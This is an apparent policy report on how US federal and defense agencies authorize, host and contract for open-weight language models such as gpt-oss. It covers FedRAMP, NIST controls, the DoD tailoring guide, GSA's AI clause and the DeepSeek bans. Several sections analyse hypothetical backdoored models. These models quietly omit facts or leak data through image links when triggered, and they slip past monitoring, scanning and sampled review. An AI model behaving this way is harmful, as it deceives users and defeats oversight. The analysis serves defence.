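None of the Bedrock or GenAI.mil approvals described here extends to Secret information, which needs IL6. A provider generally cannot get an IL6 authorization until it has a contract, because the government clears a company's buildings for classified work only when a contract calls for it. The department may run penetration tests on an IL6 service at any time. Particle.news' *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil as It Presses AI Firms* cites a February 2026 Reuters report that the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to put their tools on classified networks with fewer restrictions on use. The report did not describe a signed agreement.

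Open-weight models have an advantage on closed networks because they can run without any connection to the developer. Molly Montgomery, Meta's public policy director, said in AWS's 2025 announcement that Llama could serve "secure or disconnected environments at a lower cost".

### The department's newer approval process

Until recently, military systems got their ATOs through the process in the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which divides a system's life into five phases. A chart in the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches the phases to the steps of the older framework:

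| New phase | Steps of the older framework |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select controls |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorize |
| Operations | Monitor |

The authorization decision remains part of the Onboard phase, but it is supposed to be revisited more often. Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense* that people often treated an authority to operate (ATO) as an endpoint, and that under the new process they should treat security as a continuing state. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* lists ten principles, including continuous monitoring, a "real-time" ATO, and the reuse of assessments across the department.

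Monitoring current data should improve how most security problems are handled. An authorizing official can act on an unpatched server within days, when the older process might have left it until the next review. A backdoor in a model is harder to catch because monitoring mostly works by detecting changes or unusual behavior, and even after a trigger appears, the only sign may be a well-written paragraph that leaves something out.

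Testing is more promising. Katie Arrington, who led the change as acting chief information officer, told GovCIO that the department needs "red team capability", meaning staff who attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The department could have a red team attack the model as well as the network, though the team would still have to guess the trigger.

Reusing DISA's assessments saves each unit from repeating months of work on a service that DISA has already reviewed. But if DISA's file on Bedrock doesn't cover how OpenAI trained gpt-oss, every unit that relies on the file starts without that information.

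## What must an agency do to run downloaded weights itself?

An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own servers needs an authorization to operate (ATO) from its own authorizing official. It generally needs nothing from FedRAMP. The official must judge both the servers and the model without the outside assessment that comes with a certified cloud service.

### Why FedRAMP does not apply

Young's memorandum excludes a system from FedRAMP if it serves only one agency's operations and the agency doesn't offer it as a shared service or divide responsibility for it with customers. FedRAMP says on its help site that the program "does not apply to private cloud deployments". The 2026 rules also exclude software that a cloud company delivers separately for an agency to install and run. FedRAMP calls such software "entirely outside the scope".

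An agency can run gpt-oss without owning the hardware by renting machines from a commercial cloud and installing the model in its own section. FedRAMP covers the rented cloud but not the software installed there. It would cover the same weights on those machines if a company ran them as a service for several agencies.

An agency loses the FedRAMP exclusion if it hosts applications that other agencies build and manage. The Department of Agriculture runs a cloud platform of this kind, which is in scope because the department shares responsibility with the agencies that use it. The General Services Administration runs Data.gov entirely by itself, so that site is out of scope even though other agencies use it. An agency's model server would be in scope if other agencies could build applications on it. Classified systems and national security systems are outside FedRAMP in any case, according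 to the scope section of the memorandum that FedRAMP reproduces.

An official who approves a certified cloud service starts with a file of security information. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025) stated that officials should presume this file adequate for their decision, but left them "entirely responsible" for that decision. An official who approves a self-hosted model has no such file and must get all the evidence from the agency's own staff. This is a real loss when assessing the servers, but it matters less for the weights because a FedRAMP file need not contain anything about a model's training.

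### One model through the Risk Management Framework

Most federal ATOs follow the seven-step procedure in NIST's Risk Management Framework. Suppose an agency that inspects workplaces wants to run gpt-oss-120b in its own data center. Staff would use it to summarize workers' complaints, suggest which workplaces to inspect first, and write queries for the agency's database.

In the first step, prepare, the agency names the people responsible and draws the system's boundary. The boundary includes two servers, the inference software, the model's files and the web page where staff type their requests. The login service and the office network have their own ATOs and stay outside. The agency would do better to list the weights by exact name and version. Agencies have a lot of freedom in drawing boundaries, and if this one treated the weights as a detail of the software, an engineer could swap in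 another model without having to update any document.

The second step is to categorize the system. Complaints contain the names of workers, whose employers might retaliate if a name leaked, so the agency rates confidentiality moderate. Integrity is harder to rate. A bad summary would delay a case, a serious but limited harm. But if the system also ranked inspection priorities, an error could leave a dangerous machine running until it kills someone, which would call for a high rating. The agency therefore leaves the priorities to its inspectors and keeps the system at moderate.

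Next the agency selects its controls, starting from the moderate baseline. It may add or remove controls if it explains why. One control worth adding is provenance, which is not in the moderate baseline and calls for a documented history of a component and its changes.

To implement the controls, engineers download the weights on a separate machine, check the files and copy them to the servers. They block outgoing connections from those servers. They give the inference software its own account, which can read complaint files but not change them, and set up the web page to log every prompt and answer.

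In the fifth step, assess, someone who did not build the system examines the documents, interviews staff and tests the safeguards. For example, the assessor tries to reach an outside website from the model server and confirms that the attempt fails. The baseline was not designed around language models, so the agency must decide how to test the answers. It has the model summarize 300 old complaints and compares the results with summaries that inspectors wrote. This is a good check of ordinary competence, but it would expose a backdoor only if one of the 300 complaints contained the trigger.

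In the sixth step, authorize, the official decides whether to approve the system. Missing training data can't go on the list of known weaknesses with a repair date, as an unpatched server can, because the agency has no way to obtain it. The official has to accept that uncertainty or refuse the system. Here the official signs an ATO with three conditions. An inspector must read the original complaint before closing a case, an analyst must review each query before running it, and nobody may replace the weights without the official's approval. These conditions probably reduce the risk from a possible backdoor more than most of the baseline controls do.

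The last step, monitor, continues for as long as the system runs. Staff install patches, read the logs and repeat some of the tests. An advantage of self-hosting is that downloaded weights stay the same until the agency replaces them, so the official knows which model the approval covers. With a hosted assistant, the supplier can change the underlying model.

### Eight controls, applied to weights

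The inspection agency's data center already has an ATO, and the new system can inherit some of its controls. The table covers eight controls relevant to the model, identified by their NIST codes.

| Control | Inherited or the agency's own | Evidence that would satisfy an assessor | Where it fails to fit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier assessment (SR-6) | Own | A review of the developer's ownership, location and security record | It covers the company, not what the model learned |
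| Component authenticity (SR-11) | Own | A record of the download and proof that the files are the developer's | A genuine file can contain a backdoor |
| Baseline configuration (CM-2) | Inherited for the operating system, own for the model | Exact versions of the weights, tokenizer, chat template, inference software and settings | It records which weights are running, not how they behave |
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) | Scanning tools inherited, scans of this system its own | Recent scan reports, with each serious finding repaired or explained | Scanners have no list of known flaws to compare the weights with |
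| Integrity checks (SI-7) | Own | A matching checksum, or digital fingerprint, whenever the software loads the weights | An unchanged file may have been bad from the start |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Login service inherited, permissions its own | A list of what each user and the model's account can reach, with tests of the limits | It limits what the model can reach, not what it tells people |
| Network boundary (SC-7) | Outer firewall inherited, rules for the model server its own | Firewall rules and a failed test connection to the internet | Staff carry the answers across the boundary themselves |
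| Monitoring (SI-4) | Central alerts inherited, prompt and answer logs its own | Working alerts, and a record that someone reads the logs | A corrupted answer can look like any other answer |

The controls the agency can inherit are mostly those for buildings, networks and logins. It can inherit almost none for the model's origin, because nobody in the data center has looked into that before.

Supplier assessment normally depends on a commercial relationship. An agency buying software can send the vendor a questionnaire and withhold the contract until the vendor answers. A developer that posts weights publicly has no obligation to answer. For gpt-oss this problem is manageable because OpenAI is a large American company that already sells to the government. It would be much worse for a modified copy of gpt-oss uploaded by an anonymous user.

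A vulnerability scanner compares installed software with public lists of known flaws. It would quickly flag an outdated copy of vLLM, but it can't detect that some of the model's 120 billion weights produce a bad answer to one particular phrase. The scan would report no findings, and an official could easily take that to mean the model itself had been checked.

### What isolation can contain

A language model on its own only produces text. It can send an email, change a record or run a program only if the agency connects it to software that does those things. The agency can therefore limit the direct harm from a bad model by restricting its connections, without understanding the weights.

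Suppose a trigger in a complaint causes the model to try to send workers' names to an outsider. A direct transmission fails because the server has no route to the internet. An attempt to delete the complaint also fails because the model's account can only read files. NIST's draft guidance (2026) applies the principle of least privilege to machines and AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving each service its own identity with access to only specific datasets. Under this approach, the inspection agency's model could open the complaint but not the personnel files on the next server.

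Image links are an easily missed way for data to leak. If the web page displays images, the model could put a worker's name in the address of an image link. The employee's browser, which does have internet access, would then send out the name when it tried to fetch the image. The agency can prevent this by displaying answers as plain text.

Isolation does not stop a model from giving wrong answers. For example, the model could leave a blocked fire exit out of an inspector's summary whenever a certain employer's name appears. The omission would break no firewall rule or file permission, and the summary would still be clear and well organized.

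Code is a harder case because someone will run it. Suppose an analyst asks for a query that lists employers with repeated violations, and the model adds a condition that drops one company. The query runs with the analyst's permissions, so the strict limits on the model's account no longer apply. A careful reviewer might spot the extra condition in a ten-line query, but would be less likely to spot it in a thousand-line program, particularly after the model has produced working code for months.

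The agency can check a sample of the model's work against the originals, but sampling will miss most rare failures. If 10 of 10,000 complaints contain a trigger, a random check of 5 percent has only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer might also take that one for an ordinary mistake. Running a second model from another developer and sending disagreements to a person would cover every complaint, but it would cost more, and the two models would also disagree for many harmless reasons.

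The official's most useful decision is therefore what the agency may use the model's answers for. Isolation makes a self-hosted model a reasonable choice for work that someone will check anyway, but it is a poor reason to rely on the model's answers unchecked.

### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

NIST is writing guidance to help agencies adapt their controls to AI, but it has not yet published the part they need most for language models. The main project is a set of overlays, each of which adjusts the general catalogue of controls for one kind of system by adding controls, setting values such as how often to scan, or explaining what a control means in that setting.

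NIST is behind schedule on its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and initially aimed to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, with new targets of April to June for the first draft and 2027 for the finished series. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists only the concept paper and the outline. That update renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

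The January outline covers predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine breakdowns or screen job applicants. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI, which would cover gpt-oss. The outline is still the best available guide to NIST's thinking, but parts of it fit downloaded weights poorly.

NIST distinguishes between models on an organization's own premises and models hosted by a third party. A downloaded model is on the agency's premises, but a third party trained it. For several controls on development, NIST assumes the same methods apply whether an organization trains a model itself or gets it from a vendor. Under one of these controls, developers track vulnerabilities in the model, its data sets and its tools. The agency can track the tools, but it has never seen the data sets.

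Another entry in the outline suggests quality metrics, which may include an acceptable level of trust in the training data, and says organizations should not deploy a model that fails to meet them. Applied strictly, the training data metric would rule out most open-weight models, but each organization defines its own metrics, so an agency could leave that one out and pass.

The outline lists integrity, provenance and component authenticity as controls that NIST may include, but does not yet explain how to apply them to a model. Supplier assessment is not on the list, though this may not mean much, because NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that organizations already have the moderate baseline in place. The draft text for the network boundary is mostly about preventing attackers from stealing a model or its training data. Theft of the original gpt-oss weights hardly matters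 because anyone can download them, but theft of a copy that the agency had trained further on its own complaints would matter.

None of this will be mandatory in itself, and NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find useful. The project starts from the premise, stated in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, that its controls allow organizations to manage AI risks with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". That is true of the inference software and the server, but much less true of the weights, which nobody can patch as they would a program.

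NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more general. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's broad list of security goals, to AI. The preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was open for comment from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. It covers three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. A third-party model falls under the first area, as one component among several.

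Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the profile, expected it to appear "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". An authorizing official can use the draft to organize questions about a model, but no finished federal standard settles what a good answer would be.

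NIST has moved faster on terminology. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them, with a focus on AI agents (NIST, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December. The overlay outline links each control to an attack in the catalogue's 2025 edition, so the new edition should eventually inform the overlays.

### The Defense Department's tailoring guide

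Version 2 of the Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, issued in July 2025, gives more specific advice (DoD, 2025). It splits an AI system into the model and the "infrastructure layer" that hosts it. The infrastructure layer, such as a local server, must go through the full Risk Management Framework and get an authorization to operate (ATO). The model doesn't need its own ATO. It goes through a process called Assess Only, in which staff collect evidence about the model and add it to the host system's file. The department, now called the Department of War, still lists the guide in its policy library.

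The guide comes closer than FedRAMP or NIST's drafts to covering a model's history. The file should contain the model's source, its training background, scan results and the results of cybersecurity tests. An Army office with gpt-oss could easily document the source and run the scans and tests, but it would have to rely on what OpenAI has published for the training background. The guide sets no minimum and says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough. Officials might therefore disagree about whether a page copied from the developer's website is sufficient to approve the model.

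In one passage, DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a data set. It wants staff to assess both for integrity, code quality and supply chain risk, and warns that failing to do so may expose the system to backdoors. This is sound advice for a model the military trains itself, but an office that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have the training data, so it can't assess the part that matters most for a backdoor. It could do much more with a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

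Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization. But staff must first check that the model won't bring unacceptable risk, and the authorizing official decides whether a new authorization is necessary. This is a better way to catch a doubtful model than FedRAMP's notice after the fact, if the official knows what to ask.

Two other passages in the guide could let a backdoor go unnoticed. The guide describes monitoring as a way to detect "deviations from expected, trained behavior", but a backdoor is trained behavior, even though the agency doesn't expect it. The guide also tells authorizing officials that they are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. A backdoor that makes a model give a false answer to a trigger is a security problem that looks like a performance problem, so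 cybersecurity staff and the people testing accuracy could each assume the other team was handling it.

Defense organizations have considerable discretion over all this. The guide describes itself as tailoring advice and best practice, and it cites binding policy where that exists. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation.

### gpt-oss on disconnected military networks

The military has a stronger reason than most civilian agencies to host models itself, because some of its networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no internet connection.

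WIRED reported on this use of gpt-oss in November 2025. CSET, the Georgetown research center whose analyst Kyle Miller contributed to the story, says in its notice *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) that the military and its contractors were interested in AI that was secure, offline and customizable. Briefly's summary of the article, of the same title, adds that gpt-oss did worse than competing models in early evaluations, and that organizations often combine several models to offset each one's weaknesses. OpenAI was also late to this market, and Lilt, a translation company that supplies the military, had previously used Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or its own models for offline work.

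The story showed strong interest and some early adoption. It is weaker evidence that gpt-oss had become a standard military tool.

An air gap is the strongest form of isolation. A model on an air-gapped network can't send secrets to its developer or anyone else on the internet, and an outsider can't log in to use it. But information still has to get in, and it can contain a trigger. In translation, which is Lilt's line of work, analysts might carry foreign documents onto a closed network, and whoever wrote a document could have put a trigger in it. The model might then leave a sentence out of the translation, and an analyst who doesn't read the language would be unlikely to notice.

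Disconnection also slows routine security work. Staff have to bring in patches and lists of new vulnerabilities by hand, and the developer can't see when its model misbehaves. If researchers reported finding a backdoor in gpt-oss, someone on the closed network would have to hear about it and take the model out of service. An authorizing official could require a named person to follow such reports and keep an older or different model ready as a replacement.

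Later public announcements have mostly been about models that companies host, such as gpt-oss on Amazon's cloud and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added ChatGPT after months of security testing. However, that product doesn't use an agency's own copy of gpt-oss. Scale AI's work for its military customer is closer to what WIRED described, but it involves a different model, Nemotron.

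The hosted products come with people as well as software. In its account of an agreement to supply AI to the military, OpenAI promised to provide engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A unit that downloads gpt-oss gets no such help by default. It gains control over its data and doesn't depend on the supplier to keep the model available, but its own staff have to notice when the model goes wrong.

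## What do federal purchasing terms require of open-weight models?

Federal purchasing terms put duties on the company that sells an AI product to the government and place few on a developer that only posts weights for download. The most detailed terms are in GSAR 552.239-7001, a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP. The clause has been in force since 19 October 2026. It defines open-weight models and treats them less favorably than fully open ones.

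### Permission to buy and security approval

GSA's OneGov program negotiates discounts with technology companies for the whole government. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that OpenAI was moving from a flat fee to a usage-based discount when the agreements for Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini were about to expire.

In September 2025 GSA also made a OneGov arrangement with Meta for Llama. Meta already gave the weights away, so there was no price to reduce. The arrangement made Llama easier to adopt, but an agency running the model on its own server still needed an ATO. Security approvals were separate from the arrangement, and Amazon had obtained FedRAMP High and IL5 approval for Llama in GovCloud three months earlier.

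An agency that buys a hosted service usually needs both a purchasing agreement, which sets prices and obligations, and a security approval, which is based on an examination of the system. An agency that downloads weights and runs them itself has no seller to contract with, so GSA's clause affects it only if it hires a company to supply the system.

TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, argued that GSA's clause added duties on incident reporting, logs and audits on top of FedRAMP, which exists so that each purchasing program does not need its own security rules. GSA had already given FedRAMP's procedures priority where they conflicted with the clause over incidents. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft also accepted FedRAMP compliance as proof that a contractor kept government data separate from other customers' data.

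### From the March draft to the text in force

The clause is based partly on M-25-22, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum on buying AI. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes both as part of a longer federal effort to steer agencies toward AI developed and produced in the United States. GSA took its definition of "American AI Systems" from the memorandum, but its first draft of the clause went well beyond steering agencies toward such systems.

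GSA published that draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. It allowed contractors to use only American AI systems and prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled. The law firm Jenner & Block warned that this included foreign open-source components. For example, using a tokenizer written by a French company would have broken the rule.

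The March draft would also have made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", meaning anyone who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract. Meta licenses Llama to everyone who downloads it, so a contractor using Llama would probably have been responsible for Meta's compliance with the contract, even if Meta didn't know about it.

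GSA published a second draft on 17 June, and its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained that the draft replaced the outright ban with a duty to maximize the use of American AI. The draft still barred core components controlled by an adversary government but allowed incidental foreign parts, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026).

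The June draft still had the problem of the absent developer. It assigned duties to four roles: LLM developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties had to reach companies that might not be party to the main contract. A company that had trained a model and posted it online was a developer even if it had never dealt with the government.

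GSA announced the final version of its AI contract clause on 28 September, according to Inside Government Contracts. It is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Such a deviation remains binding until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation (GSA, 2026). For existing contracts, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, decides whether to add the clause. GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

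| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | AI capabilities in general | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Products with an LLM as a material feature that handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Core components under adversary-government control barred | Rules on origin and control remain, with an exception for some open models |
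| Other companies involved | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vetting | No separate standard, but the contractor answers for service providers | Due diligence over all four roles | Best efforts to vet subcontractors |

### Three definitions of openness

The final clause has three new terms for open AI. Wiley's alert gives the definitions, which are more exact than everyday usage:

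- An **Open-Weight Model** is an LLM whose parameters, another word for weights, are publicly available, but whose corresponding training code and data are not.
- A **Fully Open Model** is an LLM whose architecture and parameters are public, along with its code for training, validation, inference and data processing, and its datasets for training, validation and testing. All of this must be available for inspection.
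- An **Open-LLM Component** is a part of an LLM that is free and open-source software. It must be available as source code, under a license that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it.

By these definitions, gpt-oss is an open-weight model, and Olmo 3 is the clearest candidate for a fully open one. Inference software such as vLLM could be an open component. The gpt-oss weights probably don't qualify as one, however permissive their license, because learned numbers are not source code. GSA defines open-weight models separately, which supports this reading.

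A model whose developer published the weights and training code but held back part of the data would not qualify as fully open, and it would not clearly meet the definition of open-weight either. NVIDIA publishes datasets and training recipes for Nemotron, but a contractor would have to check that NVIDIA had released everything the fully open definition requires, including the test datasets.

Further training can also change a model's category. Olmo 3 is fully open, but if a contractor trained it on a customer's private letters, the adapted version would no longer be fully open because outsiders could not inspect those letters.

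### What the contractor has to do

The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent, an LLM-enabled document tool or a similar product, provided the language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause does not apply if the contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems, or if the government neither needs nor uses a product's LLM features.

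When the clause applies, the prime contractor (the company that signs with the government) must include the clause's terms in subcontracts with companies that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data as part of the purchase. This requirement is called flow-down. The contractor must also use best efforts to carry out due diligence when it chooses and oversees subcontractors, and must keep records of this. It also collects attestations, in which subcontractors formally confirm that they comply.

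It is unclear whether "best efforts" is a stricter standard than the due diligence required by the June draft. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, presented it as stricter. Under Wiley's wording it could be less strict, because a duty to try to investigate is lighter than a duty to investigate. A contractor that has kept good notes would probably be safe under either reading.

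The deadlines for giving notice are clearer. A contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, and seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the model's output, weakens its safety guardrails, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. The March draft had a similar seven-day rule, and also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new model for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn.

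Neither deadline fits a hidden backdoor well. The seven-day rule covers changes, but a backdoor in downloaded weights would have been there from the first day of service. A contractor unaware of the backdoor would also have no violation to report.

Unlike FedRAMP, the clause also gives the government a contractual right to test the model itself. The provision Will quotes covers automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. This testing is useful for finding ordinary errors, and an agency with doubts about a model could use the right to run its own attacks. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time.

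### A service built on gpt-oss

A small company sells an agency a tool that drafts replies to veterans' letters about their benefits. The tool uses gpt-oss, which the company downloaded and runs on its own servers. The clause applies because the agency is buying an LLM-enabled document tool and putting government data into it. OpenAI published the model's weights but has not signed any agreement covering the tool.

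The company first has to work out whether OpenAI is its subcontractor. The clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The letters never leave the company's servers, so OpenAI doesn't meet the second half of the definition. On this reading, the company doesn't have to pass any terms to OpenAI or collect an attestation from it.

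Prime contractors do not have to pass down the requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control for a fully open model or an open component. This exception does not cover models that are only open-weight. It is less important than it looks, because it matters only when there is a subcontractor to pass the requirements to, and a developer does not become a subcontractor merely by posting its weights.

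There would be a subcontractor if the company paid another firm to host the model. The host would receive the veterans' letters and run the LLM, so it would have to accept the clause:

| How the company runs the tool | Who must accept the clause as a subcontractor | Must the terms on foreign origin and control be passed down? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss on its own servers | Nobody | No subcontractor to pass them to |
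| gpt-oss on another firm's service | The hosting firm | Yes |
| Olmo 3 on another firm's service | The hosting firm | No, though the other terms still apply |
| A closed GPT model on OpenAI's service | OpenAI | Yes |

The asymmetry therefore mainly affects hosting firms. A host can promise to protect the letters because it controls the servers, but it knows no more about how gpt-oss was trained than anyone else who has downloaded it. As with supplier assessment, the terms on origin would be much easier to meet for gpt-oss itself than for an anonymous modified copy. Separate bans may also apply to a model from China.

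There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of model differently, because outsiders who can examine a model's data and code depend less on its maker's reputation. But the definition of a fully open model requires only that the data and code be available for inspection, so a model could qualify on the day of its release, before anyone had looked at the data.

Will reported that the company, as prime contractor, remains responsible for implementing the clause, and that the exception covers only what the company must pass down. The company must still make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately. It can configure gpt-oss by writing careful instructions and testing the replies, but OpenAI trained the model long before the contract existed.

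### What NVIDIA and Palantir objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) described two opposite complaints about open models, one from companies that publish them and one from companies that build on them.

NVIDIA, which publishes Nemotron and had co-signed a July industry letter defending open weights, objected that the June draft put duties on publishers who might never receive government data. Such publishers could not fulfill those duties, so the rule would in effect shut their models out of government contracts. Bruce Andrews, NVIDIA's chief external affairs officer, proposed another principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

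Palantir, whose software platform lets customers use other companies' models, said it was "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform to the rule's standards for models it does not control. Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to issue such a government-wide rule and asked the agency to withdraw it.

Trade associations took up both complaints. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers, and ACT (2026) wanted GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers that host no service. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers, arguing that companies providing a service with someone else's model would probably be unable to comply. Each request makes sense for the group's own members, but if GSA had granted both ACT's and BSA's, nobody would have been answerable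 for an ordinary commercial service built on downloaded weights.

GSA largely accepted NVIDIA's argument. It deleted the four role definitions and tied flow-down to the handling of government data, which exempts a publisher that only posts weights. NVIDIA's principle works well for privacy but, like FedRAMP's rules on changes to a service, does little about backdoors. The June draft would have required the contractor to exercise due diligence over the model's developer. The final clause requires it to vet only subcontractors, so our company has to investigate a firm that stores the letters but not the one that trained the model that processes them. The rules on origin might lead our company to identify the developer, but not to find out what was in the training data.

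Palantir got much less. GSA softened some duties to reasonable efforts and, for contracts the government ends for cause, capped the contractor's share of the cost of shutting the system down at 25 percent of the order. But a platform is still responsible for the product it sells, no matter who trained the model inside it. There is a good argument for this, because the platform chose the model and is the only party with a contract the government can enforce. Palantir and NVIDIA did not respond when FedScoop asked for their views on the final text, and Microsoft declined to comment (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

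The clause may discourage the use of open-weight models without prohibiting it. A contractor that buys access to a closed model from its developer can have the developer accept the clause and attest to compliance. One that downloads gpt-oss saves the fee but has no one to share responsibility with if the model has problems.

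## Can an agency use an open-weight model from China?

Federal bans on Chinese AI mostly name one developer, DeepSeek. The Pentagon must keep DeepSeek's models off its systems, and civilian agencies have orders to remove the company's products. No general ban prevents an agency from using another Chinese company's model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but the agency still needs an ATO and may have stricter rules of its own.

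The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that BSA, the software industry group, was lobbying Congress to keep open-weight models available, partly because they lower the cost of AI.

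### What the American bans cover

Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, requires the Pentagon to remove within 30 days any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The ban also covers companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The full text is in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

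The ban depends on who developed the AI, not where it runs, so it covers both DeepSeek's phone app and a copy of its weights on an Army server with no internet connection. Contractors may not use DeepSeek to perform a Pentagon contract, though they may use it for other customers. The Secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical work, but must then take steps to reduce the risk.

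Congress was less strict about other Chinese developers. It required the Secretary only to "consider issuing" guidance against models from a wider group, which includes any AI company domiciled in China. If the Secretary does issue guidance against a model, contractors must stop using it on Pentagon work too. The statute is narrower than the outright ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. An Army office that wants to use Kimi K3 has to find out whether the Secretary has issued guidance against it.

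The same act bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* lists "covered application" as a defined term. That phrase suits an app or an online service better than a file of weights, so an official with downloaded weights would need to check whether the definition covers them.

An order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes it in detail. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which makes it broader than the Pentagon's ban. Downloaded weights are a DeepSeek product on any ordinary reading, and an American company's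 chatbot built on them would be a third-party product.

An agency could ask for an exception within 60 days by showing, for example, that removal would harm a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides these requests. Bot Mutiny pointed out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. If they ran from the July date, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

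The DHS order does not cover civilian agencies' national security systems. The ones at intelligence agencies fall under the separate ban, but none of the three measures appears to cover those at agencies outside both defense and intelligence.

### Pending bills and bans abroad

Congress may soon widen the bans. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 defense act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The drafts include provisions on buying AI and on adversaries' AI capabilities, according to the legal research group LawAI. The final text could therefore change the Pentagon's position on models other than DeepSeek.

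The No Adversarial AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP. He said in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that the bill would ban "all foreign adversary AI models" from federal systems. It had not passed when he said this in October. If it passes, the ban would cover Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as well as DeepSeek.

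Other governments acted earlier, mainly against the online service. In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on staff computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). They were worried about data collection and leaks. That same month, Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. A downloaded model could count as a product under Australia's order, but blocking a website doesn't stop a ministry from running weights already on its own server.

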